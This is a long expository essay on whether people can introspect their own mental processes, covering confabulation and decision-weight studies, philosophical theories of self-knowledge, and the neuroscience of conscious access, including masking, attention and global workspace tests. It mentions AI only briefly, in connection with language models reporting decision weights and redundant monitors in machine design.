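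Mental arithmetic shows what people can and can't report about their thinking. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 might say, "Ten sixes are sixty, seven sixes are forty-two, so a hundred and two." She can report these intermediate results because each one passes through short-term memory. If we ask how she knew that seven sixes are forty-two, she has no steps to report, because she recalled the answer directly, as she would her mother's maiden name.

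Ericsson and Simon could accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's findings on this basis. The position of the stockings probably never entered the shoppers' short-term memory as a reason, so we shouldn't expect them to report it. Reports should be good when people attend to the steps of a task.

Hamilton and Sanford's letter-order experiment, in which response times matched people's accounts of how they had decided, fits this prediction. A person who checks whether R comes before P by reciting "P, Q, R" has each letter in mind and can report it, whereas someone who does the same task by just seeing that the order is wrong has only the answer to report. People who recited the letters couldn't easily have inferred this from their own slowness, because they might also have been slow for another reason, such as hesitation.

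Nisbett and Wilson's answer to evidence of this kind was that people often describe intermediate results and believe they are describing the process itself. Their example comes from a puzzle set by Norman Maier in 1931, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at the same time. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. A psychology professor who solved it reported an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that he had the image and that it might have helped him, but denied that it was the process by which he solved the problem.

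This reply protects Nisbett and Wilson's claim by making it true by definition. If a process is whatever carries a person from one thought to the next, nobody can report a process, because anything she reports counts as another product. Early critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly could not report. In the everyday sense, though, reciting "P, Q, R" is how the person solved the problem, and she can tell us about it.

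*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related argument about the stockings, that sceptics have confused a decision process with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and came to favour one, without knowing what made her favour it. The article also objects that sceptics treat reasoning and remembering as introspection. I find the distinction between process and causes useful, but it concedes much of the sceptics' point, because people who ask "Why did you choose that one?" usually want to know about the causes.

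### Was position really the cause?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that the shoppers were wrong to dismiss position as a reason for their choice. They argue that a fair test of awareness must ask about the information that drove the choice. In their view, the stockings study doesn't meet this relevance requirement, because Nisbett and Wilson only assumed that position itself was the cause.

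Suppose a shopper examined the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one as her favourite unless it seemed worse than the one before. With four identical pairs, this rule would often lead her to the pair on the far right. Position would then predict her choice even though she never considered it. She could honestly say that she hadn't chosen the pair for where it lay, since any pair she examined last would have done equally well. Nisbett and Wilson had similarly suggested that shoppers might have a habit of looking around before committing themselves, which would favour the garments they saw last.

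This explanation justifies the shopper's denial better than it justifies her reason. If she said that the pair had a finer knit, she was still wrong, because the pairs were the same. She could have correctly said, "It was the last one I looked at, and it seemed as good as the others," but no one said anything like that. Still, the interviewers had asked which pair was the best, which more or less required an answer about quality.

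Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that a poor measure of awareness can make people look less aware than they are, but they think Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. They also argue that the mind's structure makes it likely that people can't report some of what influences them. A system can use information without recording that it did so, and it would be surprising if the brain recorded every such use.

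### Comparing stated weights with actual choices

A fairer test would use choices that depend on features people do think about, and would measure separately how much each feature counted. Psychologists have run such tests since before 1977, mostly with stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. They asked them how heavily they relied on various indicators, and compared the answers with weights calculated from their actual judgments. The reported and calculated weights differed seriously but usually agreed to some extent. Nisbett and Wilson called this agreement a "lonely outcropping of accuracy" and attributed it to training, which could have taught a stockbroker to recite the correct weights before seeing any stocks.

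Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a much larger test with ordinary people. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed on nine features, which for the homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards the participants said how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers then worked out the weights that best explained each person's choices.

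In the standard model, the value of an option is a weighted sum:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the option's score on a feature, and each w is the weight the person gives that feature. Suppose someone choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20, and everything else zero. A large home with a poor kitchen, scoring 0.9 for size and 0.2 for kitchen quality, is worth 0.715 to her. A smaller one with a perfect kitchen, scoring 0.5 and 1.0, is worth 0.575, so she should take the large one. A researcher can infer her weights from the pattern across a hundred such choices.

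Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants chose by using a weighted sum of all the features. Some people look at a single feature and ignore the rest, and others count every feature they care about equally. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum, so their studies had probably compared many people's reports with a method those people hadn't used.

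For each participant, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine weights recovered from their choices. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% described this entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

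The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Senior academics were the most pessimistic.

Nisbett and Wilson would not find these figures impressive unless participants also did better than observers. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each person in a new group all of one participant's choices, and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that participant's weights. For homes, the average correlation was about 0.63 for observers and 0.80 for participants. For films, it was about 0.32 for observers and 0.57 for participants. Participants did better even though the researchers had not paid them for accuracy.

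Nisbett and Bellows had found no such advantage, probably because of differences in method. They compared averages across groups, whereas Morris and colleagues compared each person's report with that person's own choices. Morris and colleagues also had participants make a hundred similar decisions and told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

Participants might still have been more accurate than observers without introspecting, by relying on what they already knew about themselves. Someone who has always hated small flats can predict that size will matter to her. If so, we would expect people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films to be more accurate, but they were not. Observers were also no more accurate when they resembled the participant in age, sex and similar respects. Both results count against this explanation, though not conclusively.

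Other studies have found less self-knowledge. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, asked people to choose between imaginary high schools that differed on seven features, including graduation rates and test scores. Across four studies, the average correlation between the weights people said they gave these features and the weights inferred from their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. The stated weights would have led people to a different school in 16% to 21% of decisions.

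Farber (2026) reports an even worse result for food, where the features people ranked highest matched those implied by their choices in only 12.9% of cases.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. People made 14 choices each in the first school study and 27 in the food study, so the researchers had far less information for estimating each person's weights. Errors in those estimates make people look less accurate than they are. In the newer study, people were also only slightly less accurate about schools than about films, but noticeably more accurate about homes. They may find it easier to know what matters to them in a home, or they may use simpler rules to choose one.

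The task also makes accurate reports easier by giving people a table of nine scores for each home. Normally people have to pick out a home's features for themselves, and a feature may influence them without their noticing. Language models also do well at tasks like this. In *Worth the Weight*, three recent models reported how much weight they gave each feature at least as accurately as people did.

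All these features are sensible reasons for a choice, but Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be particularly blind to what they called the "mechanics of judgment", such as the order in which they see things or a number they have just heard. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* They gave 727 people tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases, then asked them whether and how each one had affected them. The reports correlated with the actual effects at 0.3 to 0.45.

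That is inconsistent with the view that such influences are always hidden, but it still allows for a great deal of error. The question itself may also have helped, because a person who has never thought about order may start to suspect its influence once an experimenter mentions it, as some of the students did with the word pairs.

### Where the line falls

Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between mental processes, which people can't report, and their results, which they can, holds for single steps. Nobody has shown that people can report how "seven sixes" turns into "forty-two", or how one letter of the alphabet brings the next to mind. The distinction works badly for whole tasks, because many tasks consist of steps whose results people notice. Someone who can report those results in order can say how she did the task.

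Whether people can explain a choice or solution depends on whether anything that influenced it came to mind as a thought along the way. Speed is only a rough guide to this. Slow thinking tends to leave more intermediate results behind, as it did for the people who recited the alphabet. But a person who glances at the size of two homes and quickly picks the larger can still know exactly what decided it. Slow thinking can also leave nothing to report. Nisbett and Wilson describe creative workers who did not know they were still working on a problem until the solution appeared.

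Decision weights are a difficult case because a weight is a pattern across many choices, not a single thought. A person who reports a weight correctly may remember repeatedly thinking "too small" and conclude that size mattered to her a great deal. An observer who saw the same choices has no such thoughts to remember. On this account, the participant knows only the products of her mental processes, as Nisbett and Wilson claimed, and works out the weight from them. They had already conceded that someone who knows what she was attending to may explain her behaviour better than an observer can. Her report of the weight would then be partly an inference, based on evidence nobody else had.

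Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment to test whether people know more than this. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh the features of an option, and the change is hard to predict. If participants could say how their weights had shifted, common sense about choosing homes would not explain that ability. If they reported the same weights as before, they were probably relying on what they remembered thinking, or on what they already believed about themselves.

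## What kind of mechanism could give a mind access to its own states?

Philosophers have proposed several mechanisms by which people could detect their own mental states, and several ways people could know their states without detecting them. These proposals imply that people can report different states, so evidence about what people can report helps to decide between them.

### A scanner in the brain

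Armstrong called introspection "a self-scanning process in the brain". A state such as a pain causes a second state in the same brain, which carries information about the first. The person can then use that information in thought and speech. Armstrong modelled this on eyesight, in which a tree causes someone to see it. But he didn't think there was an inner eye. Renero's *Modes of Introspective Access* quotes his remark that when we are aware of our own minds "there is nothing that we are aware *with*".

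On this account, the pain and the awareness of it are separate states, so either could occur without the other. A stroke could cut the connection between them, or the scanner could misfire and register a pain that isn't there. No mental state would therefore be self-intimating, and any judgment about one's own mind could be wrong.

The scanner account also implies that a state is reportable only if it is connected to the scanner. People can report pain but not how they recognise a "b" because evolution connected the first and not the second. A creature with the opposite wiring is possible. But this explanation would fit any list of reportable states, so to test it, researchers would need to find the connections in the brain without relying on what people say.

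Jorge Morales has proposed a version that is easier to test. He treats introspection as attending to experiences that vary in strength, much as a listener tries to pick out a tone from noise. If he is right, people should be more accurate about a strong pain than about a faint itch.

Shoemaker objected that introspection is unlike perception. A ripe tomato has a certain look, but noticing that one is seeing a tomato doesn't add a second look. Defenders of the scanner theory mostly accept this, but it does little to weaken their view, because a mechanism can carry information about a state without producing any sensation of its own.

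### Copying beliefs and desires

Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, describe a scanner for beliefs and desires in more detail. They picture the mind as keeping beliefs in a "Belief Box" and desires in a "Desire Box". To believe that Socrates was an Athenian is to have a representation with that content in the Belief Box. Suppose a woman wants her father to fly to Hong Kong on Sunday. Their Monitoring Mechanism would let her know this in three steps:

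1. It copies "my father flies to Hong Kong on Sunday" from the Desire Box.
2. It puts the copy into the frame "I desire that ___".
3. It places the result in the Belief Box, where she can reason from it or say it aloud.

Nichols and Stich think a mechanism that gives a mind access to its own states would be "trivial to implement". Psychologists such as Alison Gopnik hold instead that people use the same theory of mind to understand themselves and others. Nichols and Stich reply that someone can sit still, doing almost nothing, and say in detail what she is thinking about, even though her behaviour gives her hardly any evidence to infer this from.

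Gopnik's evidence comes mainly from children. After a young child finds pencils in a sweet box, an experimenter can ask what another child will expect to find there, and what she expected before she looked. Children begin to answer both questions correctly at about four, as we would expect if they used one theory for both. But a monitor of present beliefs wouldn't help her answer the question about herself, because by then her Belief Box contains "pencils". So the finding is fairly weak evidence against a monitor.

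Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it. Their mechanism only detects states, and people use a theory of mind to reason about them. People should therefore be good at saying what they believe and want, and much worse at saying what those states caused. In one experiment, people tolerated stronger electric shocks after taking a dummy pill that they thought would cause palpitations. Most denied that the pill had made any difference. They presumably knew what they believed about the pill, but not how that belief had affected their tolerance.

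The mechanism can copy only states that have content. A general gloominess that isn't about anything in particular gives it nothing to copy. The same is true of a pain, if a pain is more than a representation of damage. Nichols and Stich suggest that separate monitors detect perceptual states, but say they have no idea how to describe the monitors further. Such monitors would take finished perceptions as input, so they would have no access to the early stages of vision.

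Goldman objected that the Monitoring Mechanism can't detect which type of attitude it is copying. Believing that it will be sunny tomorrow and wanting it to be sunny tomorrow have the same content. The second is a desire because of what it tends to do, such as leading the person to look for ways to bring it about. A simple copying device can't detect these tendencies. It also copies the content without recording how strong the belief or desire is.

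If one line runs from the Desire Box, and everything on that line gets the label "I desire", the mechanism doesn't need to check whether a state is a desire. But the boxes are only a way of drawing the mind. Nichols and Stich say that the states in a box need not share a location in the brain, so there may be no single place for the line to start. They could answer that the brain must already treat beliefs and desires differently, or desires would not move people to act. This seems right, but the mechanism still has to detect that difference, and they don't explain how.

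Goldman's own account has more steps. The person attends to a state and classifies it by type, for instance as a belief, a bodily sensation or happiness. She can also classify some of its other properties, such as how confident she is. She copies the state's content rather than classifying it, because there are far too many possible contents for her to have a category for each one. If she is fairly sure that the train leaves at nine, she classifies the state as a belief and her confidence as "fairly sure", and copies the content "the train leaves at nine". With a visual experience, she also has to translate it into the format of belief.

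On this account, people can report pains and at least some moods directly. They would lose detail when they translated what they see into beliefs about it. They could also get the type of a state wrong while getting its content right, for example by taking a hope that a friend will recover for a belief that he will. And they could know that a state is a strong desire without knowing whether it caused their choice. However, Goldman's classifier faces a version of his own objection. It needs some feature that beliefs share and desires lack, and it has to detect this feature without waiting to see what the state does.

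### Interpreting oneself

Carruthers (2009) argued in *How we know our own minds* that people always infer their own beliefs, decisions and intentions rather than detecting them. They do this with the same faculty they use to work out what others think, which psychologists call mindreading. On his account, this faculty interprets perceptions, mental images, inner speech and some feelings in light of the person's circumstances and recent behaviour, then produces a judgment such as "I intend to ring my mother". It works so fast that the person doesn't notice any interpretation.

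On Carruthers's account, a woman who says silently to herself, "I should ring Mum," works out what she intends much as she would work out a friend's intention from the same words. She has to interpret them, and she may get it wrong, since she might say them without having decided to ring.

Carruthers therefore expects people to have direct access to what they see, hear, imagine and feel, but not to their beliefs and intentions. To report a belief, they would have to interpret evidence, including inner speech that nobody else can hear, even when the report seems immediate. Alex Byrne, reviewing Carruthers's book *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that such reports could still be very accurate if the evidence is plentiful and clear.

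Carruthers supports his account with evidence of confabulation. In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), he says that the errors people make about their own thoughts directly parallel those they make about other people's thoughts. He infers that in such cases they are using mindreading on themselves. Since people can't tell these occasions from any others, he sees no reason to suppose that they use a more direct method the rest of the time.

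Nichols, Stich and Goldman accept that people sometimes learn about their own mental states by interpreting themselves, but think people also have direct access to them. Carruthers presents this as a concession they had to make because of the evidence. The concession is reasonable, though, since people may sometimes infer their own states without realising it, and this doesn't show that they always do.

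Anyone who believes people learn about their own states both directly and by interpretation should say when they use each method. Otherwise they can credit every true report to the direct method and blame every false one on interpretation. Nichols and Stich's distinction offers a partial answer, since most confabulation experiments ask people about causes, and Nichols and Stich think people always have to reason about those. But some errors are about the state itself. The split-brain patient who laughed on command implied that he found the researchers funny, and he probably didn't. Carruthers thinks healthy people make similar mistakes about their current thoughts.

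Abigail's wordless thought about her friend's car or truck is a difficult case for Carruthers. If she described it correctly, her mindreading faculty had little to interpret except her situation, and an outsider who knew she was waiting for a lift would be unlikely to have guessed that particular thought. Carruthers doubts the evidence for such thoughts, and he could say that she interpreted herself after the beep or that she had already forgotten an image she had at the time.

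Ori Friedman and Adam Petrashek raised a different objection. Suppose a man works out that Louise, an expert on British history, knows the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. He does this by drawing on his own belief about the date. They argue that if his mindreading faculty can use that belief to understand Louise, it should also be able to attribute the belief to him. Byrne thinks this confuses two kinds of access, because the faculty needs the information that the battle took place in 1066 but not the information that the man believes it did.

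If we use one faculty to know both our own minds and other people's, damage to it should impair both kinds of knowledge. Nichols and Stich argue that one kind can be impaired without the other. They say that autistic people often do badly on tests of what others believe, yet describe their own mental states in autobiographies. They claim that people with schizophrenia show the reverse pattern, reasoning well about other people's minds but struggling to report their own ongoing thoughts. Carruthers disputes both claims. An autobiography is also weak evidence of direct access, because its writer has had years to learn about herself by other means.

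### Answering a question about the world

Evans's example of the third world war suggests a way to know one's beliefs without looking inward. A woman who is asked whether she believes that whales are mammals thinks about whales, decides that they are mammals, and answers that she believes it. Philosophers call this the transparency method because she looks through the question about her mind to a question about the world.

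Byrne states the method as a rule: if P, believe that you believe that P. He compares it to the rule that if the doorbell rings, you should believe there is someone at the door. Matthew Boyle called the corresponding inference "mad", since the fact that whales are mammals is no evidence about what anyone believes. But the rule works even though its premise is bad evidence, because anyone who follows it must first take P to be true, which is to believe P. The conclusion is therefore correct even when P is false. The doorbell rule, by contrast, can produce a false belief, because a faulty bell can ring when nobody is at the door.

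Carruthers argued that the method tacitly relies on another process. If the woman answers the question about whales in inner speech, he thinks she is only expressing her belief. If she answers it without words or images, an inner scanner has to detect the answer before she can apply the rule. Byrne replies that ordinary reasoning needs no such detector. Someone who hears a kettle whistle and concludes that the water is boiling doesn't first have to notice that she believes the kettle is whistling.

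The method fits how people answer surveys, where "Do you think marijuana should be legalised?" and "Should marijuana be legalised?" seem to call for the same thinking. It also explains why people can immediately answer questions about any of thousands of beliefs that they have never thought of as beliefs.

This method is harder to apply to perception. Someone who knows that there is a red tomato in front of her can't safely conclude that she sees it, because she might know about the tomato from holding it in the dark. The method would have to use something about how the information appears to her, such as the details that only sight provides. People can also notice small lights when they press on their closed eyes, though no lights are there. Several philosophers take this as evidence that we can attend to an experience as well as to what it is an experience of.

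Byrne and others suggest that people can work out what they want by considering what would be good. This often works, but a man can agree that a run would do him good and still not want to go. On Robert Gordon's account, people consider the options and express the attitude that results. For example, when a girl is asked which ice cream she wants, she thinks about the flavours and says "I want banana", much as a younger child might just say "banana!"

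There is no obvious question about the world that people can answer to learn what mood they are in. A depressed man who considers his prospects may conclude that they are hopeless, and so learn that he believes this. But he can't infer his mood from that belief alone, because he could hold it while calm, or feel low while thinking his prospects are good.

The method works even less well for past causes. A man who uses it to explain why he chose a photograph will say what is attractive about the face, as participants in the card-trick experiment may have done. He is answering the question "What is good about this?", and his answer would be the same whether or not the good feature influenced his choice.

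### Could a rational person be blind to their own beliefs?

On Armstrong's account, someone could have beliefs and the concept of belief but lack the scanner that detects beliefs. Shoemaker called such a person self-blind. A self-blind person could learn about his own beliefs only as other people do, by observing his behaviour. Shoemaker argued that a rational person could not be self-blind.

His argument uses a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed. "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" could easily be true, since people fail to believe many true things. Yet it would be absurd for anyone to assert it. Shoemaker's argument runs roughly as follows:

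1. A self-blind man learns about the weather by looking outside, and about his beliefs by observing himself.
2. These two sources of evidence can conflict. He might see rain through the window and also notice that he has put on sandals and left his umbrella behind.
3. His best evidence would then be that it is raining and that he doesn't believe it.
4. If he says so, he doesn't properly understand what belief is, although we assumed that he did.
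5. If he understands belief well enough to avoid saying so, he will speak and act like someone who knows his own beliefs, and we have no reason to call him self-blind.

The last step is the most doubtful. A man could avoid the sentence because someone had trained him never to say it, which would not show that he knew what he believed. But Shoemaker's man is rational, so he should be able to work out that whenever he is ready to assert something, he must believe it. When he is ready to assert that it is raining, he can therefore also say "I believe that it is raining". This is in effect Byrne's rule.

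The argument gives good reason to think that a rational person with the concept of belief can find out many of his beliefs, but much less reason to think that he always knows them already. To apply the rule to a belief about the weather, he first has to consider the weather, and he may not do so. The argument also doesn't rule out that people have a scanner in addition to the rule.

Shoemaker argued that no mechanism has to connect an "available" belief, one that a person can readily use in reasoning and action, to the person's awareness of it. A person with such a belief and enough intelligence tends to say "I believe it" when the matter comes up. Shoemaker thought that having such tendencies is part of believing that one has the belief. On that view, available beliefs are self-intimating. Someone who thinks awareness is a separate state can accept that people have these tendencies but deny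 that the tendencies amount to awareness.

The argument also covers fewer states than it might seem to. It doesn't cover repressed beliefs, which are not available in Shoemaker's sense. Pain needs a different argument, which Shoemaker tried to supply, because no fact about the world lets a person conclude that he is in pain in the way that the fact that it is raining lets him conclude that he believes it is. Learning that his foot is injured, for example, doesn't let him conclude that it hurts.

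Shoemaker suggested that the brain activity underlying pain may be part of the brain activity underlying the belief that one is in pain. If so, nobody could have the belief without the pain, which would make the belief infallible. But a part can exist without the whole, so someone could still have the pain without the belief. It would take a further argument to show that pain is self-intimating, meaning that anyone in pain believes they are.

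### Designing an introspective system

Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, ask how introspection could work in any mind, rather than how it works in humans. They start with a simple mind that perceives, believes and wants, but can't represent its own states in a way that helps it control its behaviour. They then ask how an engineer could give it that ability. They count any process that provides this ability as introspection, which makes their definition wider than most, since it includes self-interpretation.

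The engineer must decide how directly the new device will respond to the mind's states. A mercury thermometer responds to temperature directly, whereas a weather app depends on a long chain of other devices. The engineer must also choose whether the output will resemble a sensation or a belief, and how much learning and attention can change how the device works. People easily learn the manners of a new country, for example, but still see a visual illusion after they know it is one.

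Most existing theories fit somewhere on this map. Armstrong's scanner is direct and produces something like a perception, while Nichols and Stich's mechanism is direct and produces beliefs. Other parts of the map are empty. Kammerer and Frankish imagine a creature that can't detect its emotions directly. A system in its brain monitors its voice, its gestures and other people's reactions, and makes it see the color red whenever these suggest anger. The creature would know at once that it was angry, with no sense of having worked this out, but its information would still come from evidence that any observer could use. So the feeling that one knows a state directly is poor evidence of a direct mechanism, in people as well as in this creature.

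The engineer also has to choose which differences between states the device will register. People can't tell by introspection how much energy a thought uses, or whether they formed a belief before the age of twelve. A computer can record how much memory a program is using and when a file last changed, and nothing about beliefs themselves prevents a mind from keeping similar records. People can't report these things because they lack a device that registers them.

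A device can also register a state but describe it in an unfamiliar way. Kammerer and Frankish describe a "controller", which represents its states only as abilities to affect the world. A person might notice that she believes her card's PIN is 3336, whereas a controller would notice only that it could withdraw money. It would have the belief but could not report it as a belief. A "phenomenalist" would represent every state as a simple feeling, as different from the others as red is from green. A "neuralist" would describe its states in the terms of brain science, as Churchland thinks people could learn to do.

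These are thought experiments, and Kammerer and Frankish leave open whether such systems would work well. Real animals may provide examples. Chimpanzees can apparently represent what another chimpanzee sees or knows, but the evidence that they can represent false beliefs is more recent and more limited. If chimpanzees can apply this understanding to themselves, they might be able to represent themselves as seeing a banana but not as possibly being mistaken about it. Researchers have also tested whether monkeys, dolphins and other animals decline a bet when they are likely to be wrong. Carruthers argues that an animal could decline such bets without representing its own uncertainty.

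Some artificial systems already track their free resources, or whether they have the knowledge a task needs. Engineers may also have reasons to build forms of introspection that evolution did not produce. For example, a machine that attackers might break into could benefit from several independent monitors of the same process, so that an intruder who disabled one would not disable them all.

People may have more than one such mechanism. Schwitzgebel doubts that introspection is a single faculty. He compares it to taking in a poster at a conference, for which people use whatever abilities help. If so, the accounts of how people know their own states don't all conflict, since a person might detect her pain, learn what she believes by considering the world, and explain a choice by interpreting her own behaviour.

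The table shows what each account implies for five kinds of state. Some entries are consequences that the philosophers did not draw themselves. Every account either rules out access to early vision or offers no route to it, but this is little evidence for any of them, since philosophers already knew that people can't report it. The accounts differ most on belief, though all of them imply that people's answers about what they believe are usually quick and accurate.

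| Account | Pain | Belief | Mood | Reason for a choice | Early vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's scanner | Direct, if connected | Direct, if connected | Direct, if connected | Only if the scanner registers what caused what | Not connected |
| Nichols and Stich's monitor | Perhaps direct, through a separate monitor | Direct, by copying | No content to copy | Inferred from a theory of mind | Only the finished perception |
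| Goldman's classifier | Direct, in fine detail | Direct: type classified, content copied | Direct, as a broad type | Not given by classification | No route |
| Carruthers's interpreter | Direct | Interpreted | Feeling direct, the rest interpreted | Interpreted | Only the finished perception |
| Transparency method | Poor fit | Works well | Poor fit | Gives good reasons, which may not be the actual ones | Only the scene itself |
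| Shoemaker's argument | Needs a separate argument | A rational person can't be blind to available beliefs | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

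## What has to be true of a state for its owner to notice it?

People's access to their own mental states varies from moment to moment. Someone may miss a faint itch during an argument and notice it a minute later. Psychologists have mostly used vision to study what makes the difference, because they can control what reaches the eye and then ask what the person saw. Their experiments show under what conditions people can report a perception, but there is much less evidence about whether the same conditions apply to thoughts and decisions.

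### Strength and time

In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds, followed by a mask of letters surrounding the place where the digit had been. They varied the delay between the digit and the mask from 16 to 100 milliseconds. Participants said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, guessing if necessary, and then rated its visibility on a sliding scale.

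The share of digits that people saw rose abruptly as the interval increased from 33 to 66 milliseconds, with an average threshold of about 44 milliseconds. Most visibility ratings were either "not seen" or near the top of the scale. The researchers mixed the intervals at random, so this is causal evidence that a difference of a few hundredths of a second can determine whether someone can report a digit.

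It is harder to say whether the extra time mattered in itself or because it made the signal stronger. One part of the brain's response began a fixed time after the digit and stopped a fixed time after the mask, as if the mask had interrupted it. An early mask therefore makes the response both shorter and weaker.

A digit could affect participants' answers even when they could not report seeing it. At intervals of 50 and 66 milliseconds, they did better than chance at judging whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 on trials where they said they had seen no digit.

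Noticing also depends on the person's condition. The person has to be awake enough, and may notice a stimulus near the detection threshold on one trial but miss the same stimulus on the next. In several experiments, brain activity just before the stimulus predicted whether the person would notice it.

### Attention

A strong signal that lasts for seconds can still go unnoticed. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counted the passes in a film of a ball game while someone in a gorilla suit, or a woman with an umbrella, walked among the players. According to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, viewers missed these events 46% of the time. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock asked people which arm of a small cross was longer, and on average 25% failed to notice a black square that appeared beside it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

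The attentional blink shows how much the brain can process a stimulus without the person noticing it. When two targets appear in quick succession, people who are busy with the first often miss the second. *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* (Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues, 2006) describes a study in which the second target was a word. For about 180 milliseconds, the visual areas responded almost identically to words that people saw and words that they missed. Yet people gave the missed words the lowest visibility rating, just as they did when there was no word.

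Experimenters choose what people attend to in these studies, so they have good evidence that attention affects what people report, but weaker evidence about how it does so. A viewer who denies seeing a gorilla may have seen it and forgotten it at once, or seen a dark shape without recognising it. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues found that people who say they noticed nothing can still be sensitive to features of what they missed.

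Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, go further and call attention a prerequisite of consciousness. This claim is difficult to test. About half of the viewers noticed the unusual visitor while they were supposed to be counting passes, and a defender can say that it caught their attention, as sudden or emotional events often do. But without a separate measure of attention, the defender could say the same about anything that anyone noticed.

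### Too weak, or merely unattended

Dehaene and colleagues use strength and attention to distinguish two reasons why people fail to report a stimulus. A subliminal stimulus is too weak to reach awareness even if the person attends to it. A preconscious stimulus is strong enough, but the person is attending to something else. The researchers also describe information that people can't report because the brain holds it in a form or place from which it can't reach the systems for speech and thought.

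| Kind of information | What happens in the brain | Can the person report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal | A weak response that fades within a second or two | No, even with attention |
| Preconscious | A strong response that stays within local circuits for a few hundred milliseconds | Not yet, but attention in time would make it reportable |
| Conscious | A strong response that spreads to frontal and parietal areas and lasts | Yes |
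| In circuits that can't broadcast | The information may guide behaviour but never spreads | No |

Attention can strengthen a subliminal response without making it reportable. In one experiment, a hidden number affected people's responses to the next number only if they were paying attention when the hidden number flashed.

Preconscious information is accessible, but the opportunity to report it may be brief. If a mask wipes out the local activity before the person attends to the stimulus, they will never be able to report it.

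Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, proposes that people miss many of their own mental events because they aren't attending to them. Suppose a woman estimates how common murders are by trying to recall some, and gives a high figure because examples come easily. She may not notice that she relied on this ease, though she could have if she had been attending to her thinking. Morris thinks the lower-level steps by which she retrieved each example would probably stay hidden even if she paid attention.

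If he is right, people in choice experiments sometimes fail to report their reasons because they are attending to something else, even though they could notice the processes involved through introspection. But Morris says there is very little direct evidence for this. Cognitive therapists report that patients become aware of automatic thoughts, such as "I always fail", once they are told to watch for them. The patients may be noticing thoughts they already had, or they may have learned what their therapists expect to hear.

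### Global broadcast

According to the leading explanation, strength and attention matter because together they let information spread. Dehaene (2026) describes a model, published by Bernard Baars in 1989, in which the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, for example on faces or spatial orientation. At any moment, only one coalition of processors sends its results to a "global workspace" of limited capacity, which broadcasts them to all the other processors. A person who sees a 7 can then say so, remember it, and add 2 to it, because the systems for speech, memory and arithmetic all have the same information.

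Dehaene's version places much of the workspace in long-range connections between frontal, parietal and other areas. In computer simulations, activity that passes a threshold reinforces itself and suddenly grows, which he calls "ignition", while slightly weaker activity dies out. This would explain why the digits went so abruptly from unseen to seen. Del Cul and colleagues found brain activity that rose as abruptly as the reports did. It began only after about 270 milliseconds and spread over frontal, parietal and temporal regions.

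However, this activity could result from noticing the digit. Someone who sees a digit also thinks about it and remembers it, which also takes brain activity. Dehaene and colleagues answer that people in the attentional-blink study made similar movements whether or not they had seen the word, yet their frontal and parietal activity still differed. This rules out the movements as an explanation, but the extra thinking could still explain the difference.

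Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tried to reduce this problem. Their group, the Cogitate consortium, brought together supporters of workspace theory, supporters of the rival integrated information theory, and researchers committed to neither. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and places it mainly at the back of the brain. Both sides agreed in advance which results would count against each theory.

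The 256 participants looked at clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button only for a few targets, so the researchers could study brain activity while people saw pictures they didn't need to report. Some participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared, and another when it vanished and the person began to see a blank screen. Many prefrontal electrodes recorded the first burst, but in the planned analysis, none of the 655 recorded both at the predicted times. A later search found one electrode that recorded both, but earlier than predicted. The method could detect the pattern, since it found both bursts in ten electrodes in visual areas.

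The researchers also tested what information the prefrontal cortex carried. A computer program could use its activity to tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was over 95% with activity from areas further back in the brain. The researchers found no sign in the electrode recordings that the prefrontal cortex carried information about which particular face or object a person was seeing, or which way a face was turned.

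The rival theory also failed a central test, because the sustained synchrony it predicted at the back of the brain did not appear. An exploratory measure found the brief link between prefrontal and visual areas that workspace theory predicted, but the planned measure did not. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a protocol for testing the two theories in monkeys and mice.

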